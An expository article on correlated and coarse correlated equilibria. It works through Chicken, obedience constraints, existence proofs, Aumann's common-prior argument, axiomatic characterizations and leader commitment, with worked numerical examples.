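# Correlated equilibria: how leadership and other information structures change what agents can coordinate on

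## Games, equilibrium and what players know when they choose

A correlated equilibrium is a way of coordinating self-interested players. A device draws a joint plan at random and privately tells each player their own part. The plan is an equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by departing from their part while the others follow theirs. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Robert Aumann introduced it in 1974, and the name came from a paper by Rosenthal the same year (Forges and Ray, 2024, *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*). It generalises the older and more familiar Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently.

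A one-shot game consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player. The payoff function assigns a number to every action profile, which is a combination of one action per player. Each player acts once, without seeing what the others have chosen. Payoffs represent a player's preferences, not amounts of money. These include preferences over gambles, so a player always prefers the gamble with the higher average payoff and is indifferent between an even chance of 2 or 7 and a certain 4.5. Economists often rank outcomes by the players' total payoff, which also assumes that payoffs are comparable across players.

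The standard small example is Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight on. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave the game these payoffs, with player 1's number first in each cell:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1 goes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

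### Best replies, mixed strategies and dominance

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' choices. If player 2 swerves, player 1's best reply is to go, which yields 7 instead of 6. If player 2 goes, player 1's best reply is to swerve, which yields 2 instead of 0. The game is symmetric, so each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does.

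Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and the player then privately draws an action. If player 2 swerves with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is 6q + 2(1 − q) from swerving and 7q from going.

One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns a player more whatever the other players do. Chicken has no dominated action, because each player's best action is the opposite of the other's. But suppose player 1 drives a tank and gets 3 from a collision, while player 2 still gets 0. Going now earns player 1 more in both columns (7 against 6, and 3 against 2), so it strictly dominates swerving. Player 2 still has no dominated action. But if player 2 knows player 1's payoffs and trusts player 1 to act on them, only the bottom row of the table matters, and there swerving beats going by 2 to 0. Player 1 gets 7 and player 2 gets 2.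 Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Player 1 needs to know only their own payoffs, whereas player 2 has to know something about player 1's payoffs and about how player 1 reasons.

Sometimes a mixture dominates an action that no single action dominates. Suppose player 1 in the original game can also brake, which is worth 6.2 against a player who swerves and 0.5 against a player who goes. Swerving does not dominate braking, since it yields only 6 against a player who swerves, and going does not either, since it yields 0 against a player who goes. But a private coin toss between swerving and going averages 6.5 against a player who swerves and 1 against a player who goes, so it beats braking in both cases. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns software designers that a program that looks for dominated actions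 by comparing actions two at a time will miss some that it could safely delete.

### The three Nash equilibria of Chicken

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. No Nash equilibrium uses a strictly dominated strategy, because a player using one would gain by switching to the strategy that dominates it. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) places the concept in a theory where each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others".

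In one equilibrium of Chicken, player 1 goes and player 2 swerves, giving them payoffs of 7 and 2. Neither can do better by changing their choice alone, because player 1 would drop to 6 by swerving and player 2 would drop to 0 by going. Reversing the roles gives another equilibrium, with payoffs of 2 and 7. Each equilibrium has a total payoff of 9. If both players swerved, the total would be 12, but this is not an equilibrium because each player would gain 1 by going instead.

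The third equilibrium is mixed. A player will randomise between two actions only if both give the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would drop the worse one. If player 2 swerves with probability q, player 1 is indifferent when 6q + 2(1 − q) = 7q, which gives q = 2/3. By symmetry, player 2 is indifferent only when player 1 swerves with probability 2/3. When both swerve with this probability, neither can gain by changing, and each has an expected payoff of 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67. Both swerve with probability 4/9, exactly one swerves with probability 4/9, and they crash with probability 1/9. There are no other equilibria, because if either player randomises, both must swerve with probability 2/3, and if neither does, only the two pure equilibria remain.

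In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs and not on their own. If player 1's prize for going against a swerver rises from 7 to 8, player 1 still swerves two times in three in the new mixed equilibrium, because player 2's payoffs have not changed. Player 2 now has to swerve only half the time to keep player 1 indifferent, and player 1's expected payoff falls from 14/3 to 4 despite the larger prize.

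Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof defines a rule that adjusts any set of mixed strategies by increasing the weight on each action that would earn more than the player's current average, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. In Chicken, if both players swerve half the time, swerving earns 4 and going earns 3.5, for an average of 3.75. Swerving beats the average by 0.25, so its new probability is (0.5 + 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. In that set, no action earns more than its player's average, so the strategies are an equilibrium. The theorem does not show how to find them.

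### Linear programs and hard problems

Finding a Nash equilibrium is in general a hard computational problem, of a type that computer scientists label PPAD, but other questions about games reduce to linear programs. Solving a linear program means choosing the values of some variables to make a weighted sum of them as large as possible, subject to inequalities on other weighted sums of them. For example, to find a mixture that dominates braking, let w be the weight on swerving, between 0 and 1, and make the margin t as large as possible subject to 6w + 7(1 − w) − 6.2 ≥ t and 2w − 0.5 ≥ t. The solution is w = 13/30 with a margin of 11/30, and because the margin is positive, the mixture strictly dominates braking. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. An algorithm whose steps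 double with every added item soon becomes too slow to use. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. This describes the worst case, so particular instances may still be easy. Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and an algorithm for one would yield an algorithm for everything in NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is still open. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of it, which researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

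### What a public coin can do

None of this explains why two drivers would arrive at an equilibrium. As Aumann pointed out, player 1 has reason to play their part only if they believe player 2 will play the matching part, and player 2 has reason to do so only if they believe the same of player 1. He wrote that to many people this will sound like "a plain old circular argument". Nash equilibrium makes sense if each player somehow knows the others' strategies, which Aumann thought a restrictive assumption. It is demanding in Chicken because the two pure equilibria favour different drivers. If each driver plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both go and both get 0.

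The drivers can coordinate by watching the same coin toss. On heads, player 1 goes and player 2 swerves, and on tails they do the reverse. Once the coin has landed, each driver knows what to expect of the other and has no reason to deviate. They never crash, and before the toss each has the same expected payoff of (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5.

Yet the coin's 4.5 is less than the 14/3 that each driver gets from the mixed equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium the drivers crash one time in nine, but four times in nine they both swerve and get 6 each, which more than makes up for the crashes. The ranking depends on the payoffs. *Correlation through Language Games* (Blume, 2025) uses a version of Chicken that pays 4 each if both swerve and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that player gets 5 and the other gets 2. In this version the coin gives each player 3.5, more than the 10/3 from the mixed equilibrium.

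Suppose the drivers agree that both will swerve when the coin lands heads. When heads comes up, each driver expects the other to swerve and can earn 7 by going instead of 6 by swerving, so the agreement collapses. The same reasoning applies to every public signal. After everyone has seen the signal, the only randomness left is what each player generates in private, so the players' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium of the original game for every signal that can occur. Their expected payoffs before the signal are therefore a weighted average of Nash payoffs. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the Nash payoffs. In Chicken it is the triangle with corners (7, 2), (2, 7) and (14/3, 14/3), so no public signal can give both drivers more than 14/3.

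Public conversation before the game reaches only the convex hull of Nash outcomes if everyone hears and understands every message, a result Blume describes as well known. Such conversation can, however, replace a public coin toss. Each driver announces 1 or 2 at the same moment, choosing at random with equal probability. If the sum is even they play one pure equilibrium, and if it is odd they play the other. A driver cannot change the odds by always announcing 1, because the other driver's number still makes the sum even half the time. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns named this device a jointly controlled lottery. The announcements must be simultaneous, because a driver who heard the other's number first could choose the parity of the sum, and so the equilibrium.

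### What each player knows, and who has committed

The coin removed the crash by changing what the drivers knew when they chose, while the actions and payoffs stayed the same. An information structure describes what each player knows about the payoffs and the others' moves at the time of choosing. Aumann formalized this as a set of possible states of the world, a probability for each state, and, for each player, a grouping of the states that player cannot tell apart. The public coin has two states, which both drivers can tell apart. If only player 1 sees the coin, player 2 has to treat heads and tails alike, so the coin is only a mixed strategy for player 1.

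Many situations fall between these cases, with players observing different but related things. A mediator is a device or third party that draws an action profile at random from a known distribution and recommends to each player their part of it, but cannot make them obey. If the recommendations are private, a driver told to swerve cannot be sure whether the other driver was told the same. That doubt can deter the driver from going, which lets both drivers swerve at the same time more often than any public coin allows.

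Outcomes depend on commitment as well as knowledge. A leader commits to a strategy first, and a follower who knows of that commitment then chooses a best reply. In Chicken, a driver can guarantee a payoff of 7 by committing to go, because the other driver's best reply is to swerve. This works only if the other driver knows about the commitment. If both drivers secretly commit to go, they crash and each get 0.

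## Correlated equilibrium and its coarse version

Whether a driver would gain by disobeying the mediator depends on how likely the mediator is to draw each action profile, so correlated equilibrium is defined by a condition on those probabilities.

### The obedience constraints

Take one player, i, and two of that player's actions, a and b. Let p(a, s) be the probability that the mediator draws the profile in which player i plays a and the others play the combination s, and let uᵢ be player i's payoff. The distribution p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every such pair of actions,

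Σ p(a, s) × [uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over every combination s of the others' actions. These inequalities are the obedience constraints.

The bracket is what player i gains by playing a instead of b when the others play s. Player i does not see s, but after hearing the recommendation a, player i should give s the probability p(a, s) divided by the total probability of hearing a. The average gain from obeying under these updated probabilities must be zero or more. Aumann multiplies by the probability of hearing a, which removes the division and leaves an inequality linear in p. If the mediator never recommends a, every term is zero and the constraint holds automatically.

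A player with m actions faces m(m − 1) constraints. These also cover disobeying by a rule, such as doing the opposite of every recommendation, because the gain from a rule is the sum of its gains after each recommendation. The constraints assume that each player knows p and that the others obey.

In Chicken, let the mediator recommend swerving to both drivers with probability 1/2, and let each of the two profiles in which one driver goes have probability 1/4. The mediator never recommends that both go. The game has four obedience constraints:

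| Driver | Recommendation | Alternative | Expected gain from obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Swerve | Go | 1/2 × (6 − 7) + 1/4 × (2 − 0) = 0 |
| Player 1 | Go | Swerve | 1/4 × (7 − 6) + 0 × (0 − 2) = 1/4 |
| Player 2 | Swerve | Go | 1/2 × (6 − 7) + 1/4 × (2 − 0) = 0 |
| Player 2 | Go | Swerve | 1/4 × (7 − 6) + 0 × (0 − 2) = 1/4 |

All four hold. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other heard "swerve", and gets 7 by going instead of 6 by swerving. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is swerving with probability 2/3, and expects 14/3 from either action. Each driver's expected payoff before the draw is 1/2 × 6 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 7 = 5.25. Their combined expected payoff is 10.5, compared with 9 from the public coin and about 9.33 from the mixed Nash equilibrium.

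No correlated equilibrium of Chicken has an expected total payoff above 10.5. Let s be the probability that both players swerve. When player 1 is told to swerve, obeying is optimal only if the profile in which only player 2 goes has probability at least s/2. By symmetry, the profile in which only player 1 goes must also have probability at least s/2. Together these two profiles have probability at least s, so s is at most 1/2. The total payoff is 12 when both swerve, 9 when only one goes and 0 in a crash, so the expected total is at most 12s + 9(1 − s) = 9 + 3s, which is at most 10.5.

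At this maximum, a driver who hears "swerve" is indifferent between obeying and going, so a slight misjudgement of the odds could lead them to disobey. Aumann's example gives probability 1/3 to each of the same three profiles. Each driver then expects only 5, but a driver who hears "swerve" expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from going, which leaves some margin for error.

### Why the recommendations must be private

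Publicly recommending that both drivers swerve would fail, as it did with the public coin. A partial leak can also make the recommendation fail. Suppose player 1 sometimes learns, along with the recommendation to swerve, that player 2 is also swerving. Player 1's obedience constraint then splits into one constraint for each thing player 1 might know, and all of them must hold. The original constraint is the sum of the new ones, so it can hold even when one of them fails. Extra information can therefore break a correlated equilibrium, but it cannot turn a distribution that violates the constraints into an equilibrium.

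Players can even gain from their own ignorance. In a three-player example from Aumann, players 1 and 2 toss a coin in private and play one of two matching pairs of actions accordingly. Player 3, who does not see the coin, chooses among three options. The middle option gives all three players a payoff of 2 whichever pair comes up. Each of the other two options gives player 3 a payoff of 3 for one of the pairs and 0 for the other, and gives players 1 and 2 a payoff of 0 in either case. Player 3 expects 2 from the middle option and 1.5 from each of the others, so player 3 chooses the middle. If player 3 could see the coin, player 3 would take the payoff of 3 each time, and players 1 and 2 would no longer have reason to play their parts. No Nash equilibrium of this game gives any player more than 1.

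### From signals to recommendations

Aumann's 1974 definition also allows players to correlate their choices by watching events that nobody intends as advice. A random device produces an output, and each player learns something about it and chooses an action based on what they learned. In one of his examples, which Forges and Ray reproduce, the device draws A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the draw was A, and player 2 learns only whether it was C. Aumann's game has three actions for each player, but the device also works in Chicken. Player 1 goes on A and otherwise swerves, and player 2 goes on C and otherwise swerves. Each of the three profiles without a crash then has probability 1/3.

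To find the achievable outcomes, it is enough to consider devices that privately recommend an action to each player. Take any device and any strategies that are in equilibrium given what the device reveals. A mediator can run the device in secret, work out which action each player would have chosen, and tell each player only that action. A player who hears "a" knows that the device has produced one of the signals after which they would have played a. Since a was a best reply after each of those signals, it is still a best reply when the player does not know which of them occurred. The players therefore obey, and the distribution over action profiles stays the same. Roger Myerson's revelation principle of 1982 extends this revelation argument to players who have private information.

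For example, suppose a device announces publicly, with equal probability, either that it will toss the public coin or that it will use the draw of A, B or C. Each method sometimes requires player 1 to swerve. When the coin requires it, swerving gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and going gives 0. When the three-way draw requires it, swerving gives 4 on average and going gives 3.5. If a mediator hides the announcement and says only "swerve", player 1 expects 22/7 from swerving and 2 from going.

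The argument does not appear in the 1974 paper, and Aumann credits a conversation with Lloyd Shapley with making the equivalence clear to him. The equivalence concerns only outcomes. Forges and Ray cite a 2020 result by Christian Bach and Andrés Perea that a device and the recommendations replacing it can leave players with different beliefs, and with different optimal actions given those beliefs. Studying what players believe when they choose therefore requires the original device.

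### The set of correlated equilibria

The distributions that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, on probabilities that add up to one, form a convex polytope. This is a solid with flat faces, and its points are the weighted averages of its corners. In Chicken, the constraints reduce to a rule about the two profiles in which exactly one driver goes. Each must be at least half as likely as both swerving, and at least twice as likely as a crash. The polytope has five corners:

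| Both swerve | Only player 1 goes | Only player 2 goes | Crash | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7, 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2, 7 |
| 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4.67, 4.67 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25, 5.25 |
| 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3.6, 3.6 |

The first three corners are the Nash equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium of any game is also a correlated equilibrium. The players randomise independently, so a player's recommendation reveals nothing about the others' recommendations, and each recommended action is a best reply to the others' strategies. The fourth corner is the distribution with the highest total payoff. In the fifth, the drivers crash one time in five and each expects less than in the mixed Nash equilibrium, yet neither gains by disobeying. A driver who hears "go" thinks the other is swerving with probability 2/3 and is indifferent between going and swerving. A driver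 who hears "swerve" knows that the other is going, and so prefers to swerve. Correlation can therefore make both players better or worse off.

In some games, correlation cannot improve on Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least a certain payoff, called their value, whatever the opponent does. A player can always ignore the mediator and use that strategy, so neither player gets less than their value in a correlated equilibrium. Neither can get more, because the payoffs sum to zero. Forges and Ray also list economic examples, including Liu's 1996 proof that the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium in a standard model of firms choosing how much to produce, with linear demand and constant marginal costs.

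Some corners of the polytope have small support, which makes them easy to describe. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2018) cites a bound by Germano and Lugosi, which states that every game has a correlated equilibrium whose support contains at most one more profile than there are obedience constraints. A game with ten players and two actions each has 1,024 profiles but only 20 obedience constraints, so some correlated equilibrium uses at most 21 profiles. If the payoffs are rational numbers, the probabilities at every corner are rational too. Linear programming can find such a corner, or the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

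### Existence without fixed points

Every finite game has a correlated equilibrium because it has a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. However, the proof of Nash's theorem uses a fixed-point theorem. Hart and Schmeidler (1989), in *Existence of Correlated Equilibria*, found an elementary proof that uses only linear duality, the theory that pairs each linear program with a second one. They extended the result to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

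The proof uses a zero-sum game between the mediator and a critic. The mediator picks an action profile, while the critic picks a player, one of that player's actions a, and a replacement b. If the player plays a in the mediator's profile, the critic pays the mediator the player's gain from playing a instead of b, or collects the player's loss if a does worse. Otherwise nobody pays. A mixed strategy for the mediator that earns at least zero on average, whatever the critic picks, satisfies every obedience constraint and is therefore a correlated equilibrium.

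The minimax theorem for zero-sum games follows from linear duality. It implies that the mediator has such a strategy if, for every mixed strategy of the critic, the mediator has a reply that earns at least zero. It is therefore enough to consider a mediator who knows the critic's probabilities. Suppose the critic puts weight y(a, b) on replacing player i's action a with b. The mediator treats the weights as rates of switching between actions, and chooses probabilities x for player i's actions that the switching would leave unchanged:

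x(a) × Σ y(a, b) = Σ x(b) × y(b, a) for every action a,

where both sums run over b. These linear equations always have a solution. If the critic puts twice as much weight on player 1 switching from going to swerving as on the reverse, the solution is for player 1 to swerve with probability 2/3. The mediator does this for every player and draws their actions independently. Independence means that the others' actions do not depend on what player i hears. Since the switching does not change how often player i plays each action, it does not change player i's average payoff either, and the critic's mixture earns exactly zero.

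Each of these replies is a set of independent strategies, but the strategy that protects the mediator against every critic is generally an average of such replies, so it may be correlated.

### Rational players with a common prior

Aumann (1987) argued that players without a mediator also reach a correlated equilibrium if they are rational and have the same prior probabilities. In his model of what players know, each possible state of the world includes every player's action. He argued that this is compatible with free choice because the model takes the view of an outside observer, who is uncertain about the players' choices in the same way as about the weather.

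Aumann then assumes that each player knows their own action and can use this knowledge to estimate what the others will do. He argues that this doesn't treat a player's own choice as evidence about other people, because players base their estimates on the information that led to the choice.

The next premise is rationality, which means that in every state, each player chooses an action with the highest expected payoff given what they know. Because this holds in every state, it is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The last premise is that the players have a common prior, so they all assign the same probability to each state before receiving any information.

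The proof averages over all the states in which player i plays a. In each of these states, a is at least as good as b given what player i knows, so a is also at least as good on average. With a common prior, this averaged inequality is the obedience constraint for a and b. The converse also holds, because any correlated equilibrium becomes such a model when each player knows only their own recommendation. The argument doesn't require players to know each other's strategies, as Nash equilibrium would. They also don't have to randomise, because each player picks a definite action and the probabilities describe the others' uncertainty about it.

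Aumann sees the common prior as the only assumption that doesn't follow from treating the players as Bayesians, who attach probabilities to everything uncertain and update them on evidence. He relies on Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which derives probabilities separately for each person, just as it does preferences. Since economists let tastes differ, one could argue that they should let prior probabilities differ too. Aumann answers that tastes are personal, whereas it makes sense to seek unbiased estimates of probabilities and to ask experts for them. People with different information may reasonably disagree, but he sees no rational basis for disagreement between people who have always had the same information. This argument is more persuasive for events with a track record than for a single meeting between two drivers, where the prior has to cover what each of them will do.

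He also points out how little the theory predicts without a common prior. In this zero-sum game, the entries are what player 1 wins from player 2:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Centre** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Top and left are the players' only optimal strategies, and in the only correlated equilibrium player 1 wins 1. Suppose instead that they never play top or left, that each remaining action is equally likely, and that they disagree about how their choices will combine. Player 1 believes that they will land on a 9 with probability 2/3, and player 2 believes that they will land on a −9 with probability 2/3. Each expects to win 3 from the other, and neither would get more than 2 by switching. Aumann calls this a subjective correlated equilibrium. An action is weakly dominated if some other action never does worse and sometimes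 does better. In any two-player game without such actions, a subjective correlated equilibrium can bring both players' expected payoffs arbitrarily close to the highest payoff each could get. In Chicken, both drivers could go, each almost certain that the other will swerve.

These examples show how much depends on the common prior, but they are not evidence that real players have one. Kadane and Larkey argued in 1982 that Bayesian theory implies nothing about what players expect of one another, and that game theorists should turn to psychology. Aumann replied that they had overlooked that a rational player has to consider how the others reason about him. Such reasoning does rule out some actions. Forges and Ray cite a 1987 theorem by Brandenburger and Dekel that ties a version of subjective correlated equilibrium to rationalizability, the theory of what players can do when all they share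 is knowledge of each other's rationality. In Chicken, however, rationalizability excludes neither action, since neither is dominated.

Even with a common prior, a driver who swerves in a correlated equilibrium of Chicken may assign any probability from 0 to 2/3 to the other driver swerving, and a driver who goes may assign any probability from 2/3 to 1. Their expected payoffs range from 2 to 7. The theorem restricts the joint distribution of actions much more tightly than it restricts one player's expectations. It also does not explain how players come to share a prior. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* shows that players can approach the set of correlated equilibria without a common prior if they play repeatedly and respond to regret about their past choices.

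### Agreeing before hearing the recommendation

Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial relaxed the definition in 1978. In their version, each player decides whether to accept the mediator's draw before hearing any recommendation. A player who accepts will play whatever part comes up, and a player who refuses picks a fixed action instead. A distribution p is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every fixed action b,

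Σ p(a, s) × [uᵢ(a, s) − uᵢ(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where the sum now runs over every recommendation a as well as every combination s. The formula is the same as before, but the sum is over the whole distribution and not over the cases in which player i hears one particular recommendation. Adding up a player's obedience constraints with the same replacement b gives this inequality, so every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. According to Forges and Ray, the word "coarse" comes from a 2004 book by Peyton Young, after researchers on learning had rediscovered the concept and named it the Hannan set.

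The existence proof also becomes simpler, as Farina (2024) shows in *Computation of exact equilibria*. The critic now names only a player and a fixed action. The mediator has each player draw independently from the critic's probabilities for that player's actions. The action the critic substitutes then has the same distribution as the one it replaces, so the critic again earns zero on average.

A variant of paper-scissors-rock shows how far the two concepts can diverge. A win pays 1, a loss costs 2 and a draw pays 0:

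| | Paper | Scissors | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paper** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 | 1, −2 |
| **Scissors** | 1, −2 | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **Rock** | −2, 1 | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator picks one of the three actions at random and recommends it to both players. If both follow the recommendation, they draw and each gets 0. A player who refuses before hearing it and plays rock faces each of the opponent's actions with probability 1/3 and expects (0 + 1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. The same is true of paper and scissors. Accepting is better, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent heard it too, and can win by playing paper.

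Every correlated equilibrium of this game gives each player exactly −1/3. Let D be the probability of a draw, W the probability that player 1 wins and L the probability that player 2 wins. Suppose player 1 always switches to the action that beats the recommendation. This turns draws into wins, which raises player 1's payoff by 1, losses into draws, which raises it by 2, and wins into losses, which lowers it by 3. Player 1 will therefore follow the recommendations only if D + 2L ≤ 3W, and player 2 only if D + 2W ≤ 3L. Adding these gives 2D ≤ W + L, so the probability of a draw is at most 1/3. The players' payoffs add up to −1 whenever someone wins, so their expected payoffs add up to −2/3 or less. But either player can secure −1/3 by ignoring the mediator and choosing at random, so both get exactly −1/3. A leader who commits first cannot do better than −1/3 either.

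Moulin and Vial's own example, which Forges and Ray reproduce, has a single correlated equilibrium:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Iterated elimination of dominated strategies leaves only top and left, where each player's payoff is 3. Drawing each cell on the diagonal with probability 1/3 gives each player an expected payoff of (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. A player who commits to a fixed action instead of following the draw expects at most 8/3, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It sometimes has player 1 play bottom, which top strictly dominates. Player 1 accepts this in advance because following the draw has a higher expected payoff than any fixed action.

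### Why two actions leave no difference

Neither example would work if the players had only two actions. Suppose a player can choose only a or b. In the coarse constraint against always playing b, the terms where the mediator recommends b are zero, because the player plays b whether or not they accept the recommendation. The remaining terms are those where the mediator recommends a, and their sum is the obedience constraint against replacing a with b. The same holds with the actions reversed. If every player has two actions, the two sets of constraints are therefore identical, so Chicken has no coarse correlated equilibrium with a total payoff above 10.5.

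A player with three actions who refuses the mediator's recommendation in favour of b plays b whether the recommendation would have been a or c. The coarse constraint adds these cases together, so a gain from obeying in one can offset a loss from obeying in the other. In the paper-scissors-rock variant, always playing paper wins 1 when the recommendation would have been rock and loses 2 when it would have been scissors. The player would like to play paper only in the first case, but cannot do so without hearing the recommendation first.

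### Is agreeing blind credible?

Both players gain by accepting the draw in the paper-scissors-rock variant, but both want to break the agreement once they learn the action drawn for them. A mediator who can only recommend actions cannot prevent that. Forges and Ray therefore describe a game in which players who accept let the mediator's device act for them. A coarse correlated equilibrium is credible when players can delegate in this way, when a contract binds them, or when they have to act without seeing what the device chose for them. Otherwise, they have reason to obey only if the distribution is also a correlated equilibrium.

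The extra commitment can benefit the players. In a class of two-player games that includes competition between two firms and the provision of public goods, correlated equilibrium offers nothing beyond Nash equilibrium, but Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta showed in 2014 that coarse correlated equilibria offer substantial improvements. Forges and Ray think these equilibria are easy to implement once somebody can organise the players to follow the rules. This condition is demanding, because an organiser who can hold two competing firms to an output plan already has much of what is needed to form a cartel.

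*Correlated optimin* (Seven, 2026) relaxes obedience differently. It evaluates a distribution by the lowest expected payoff each player would get if the others might disobey whenever that profits them. In one example with two actions per player, the only correlated equilibrium is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium, and it pays 1/2 to player 1 and 2/3 to player 2. Another distribution pays 8/15 and 7/10, and by this measure it guarantees both players those amounts. Player 2 would gain by disobeying one of the recommendations, but player 1 would still get 8/15. However, the guarantee does not cover the case where player 1 expects this disobedience. By disobeying, player 2 would always play the same action, and player 1's best reply to that action leaves player 2 with nothing.

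### Axioms for both concepts

Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, derives both concepts from general requirements on rules that assign to each finite game a set of distributions over its action profiles. The set can be read as the distributions a mediator could get players to follow. Three of the requirements are formal. The rule must admit at least one distribution in every game. It must be continuous, so that when payoffs converge, limits of admitted distributions are admitted in the limit game. The set must also be convex, so a mediator may secretly toss a coin to decide which of two admitted distributions to use.

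The other three concern how players respond to payoffs and recommendations:

- **Rationality.** The mediator never recommends an action that another single action strictly dominates.
- **Consistency.** If a distribution is admissible in two games with the same actions, it is admissible in any game whose payoffs are a weighted average of theirs. Players who would follow the mediator in either game also do so when they do not know which of the two they are in.
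- **Consequentialism.** Suppose a player gains a duplicate of an existing action, with identical payoffs for everyone. The mediator may split the recommendations of the original between the two copies in any fixed proportion, as long as the split reveals nothing about the other players.

Correlated equilibrium is the only rule that meets all six. The proof first shows that any such rule must admit every correlated equilibrium, and then that it cannot admit anything else. Chicken illustrates the second step. Suppose the rule allowed the mediator to recommend swerving to both drivers every time, which is not a correlated equilibrium. Now take another game with the same actions, in which player 1 gets 5 if both go and all other payoffs are 0. Both drivers swerving is a correlated equilibrium of that game, so the rule admits it. By consistency, the rule must also admit it in the game whose payoffs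 are the average of the two. There, player 1 gets 3.5 from going against a swerver and 2.5 from going against a driver who goes, but only 3 and 1 from swerving. Swerving is strictly dominated, so recommending it violates rationality.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is the only rule that satisfies consistency, the three formal conditions, a weaker form of rationality and a stronger form of consequentialism. Under the weaker rationality, if one of a player's actions strictly dominates all their others, the mediator must recommend it at least some of the time. The stronger consequentialism lets the mediator split recommendations between duplicate actions in any way. Suppose player 1 can swerve left or right with the same payoffs. If the mediator says "left" only when player 2 is also swerving, player 1 can infer from "left" that player 2 will swerve, and will go. Correlated equilibrium therefore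 fails the stronger requirement. Coarse correlated equilibrium meets it because a player who has accepted in advance, or who ignores what the recommendation reveals, does not care how the mediator splits it.

By Brandl's account, these axioms are equivalent to assuming that players maximise expected utility and update their beliefs on what they hear. Consistency includes part of this assumption, since it replaces uncertain payoffs with their averages. The framework also assigns a single distribution to all the players, so it assumes the shared probabilities that Aumann had to defend.

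Most of the axioms are necessary. Nash equilibrium satisfies all the axioms that characterize correlated equilibrium except convexity, and the rule that admits only distributions with the highest total payoff satisfies all the axioms for the coarse version except weak rationality. Brandl leaves open whether either result needs continuity, whether the coarse version needs convexity, and whether Nash and correlated equilibrium are the only rules that satisfy the axioms for correlated equilibrium once convexity is dropped.

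## One leader and one follower

In a correlated equilibrium, every player is free to disobey the mediator. In a leadership game, one of the two players, the leader, gives up that freedom by committing to a mixed strategy. The follower learns her probabilities, but not which action she will draw, and then replies. Many authors call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published a model of commitment in 1934.

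Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, illustrate the idea with a standard example in which player 1 is the leader:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players choose simultaneously, U strictly dominates D, so no mediator can get player 1 to play D. Player 2 therefore expects U and plays L. The only correlated equilibrium is (U, L), and each player gets 1.

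If player 1 commits to D, she gets 2, because player 2 replies with R. She does better by committing to U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51. Player 2 then expects 0.49 from L and 0.51 from R, so he still plays R, and her expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. If she plays U with probability exactly one half, he is indifferent between L and R, and if he plays R, she gets 2.5 and he gets 0.5. If she plays U with any higher probability, he switches to L and she gets at most 1.

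Her commitment has to bind her after the draw. When the draw is D, she would gain 1 by playing U instead, and if player 2 thought she could do that, he would go back to L. The draw also has to stay hidden from player 2, because if he saw it, he would play L after U and R after D, and she would average only 1.5.

Having more options can hurt a player who cannot commit. If D were player 1's only action, player 2 would play R and player 1 would get 2. Adding U to the simultaneous game lowers player 1's equilibrium payoff to 1. An extra action cannot hurt a leader in this way, because she can commit never to use it.

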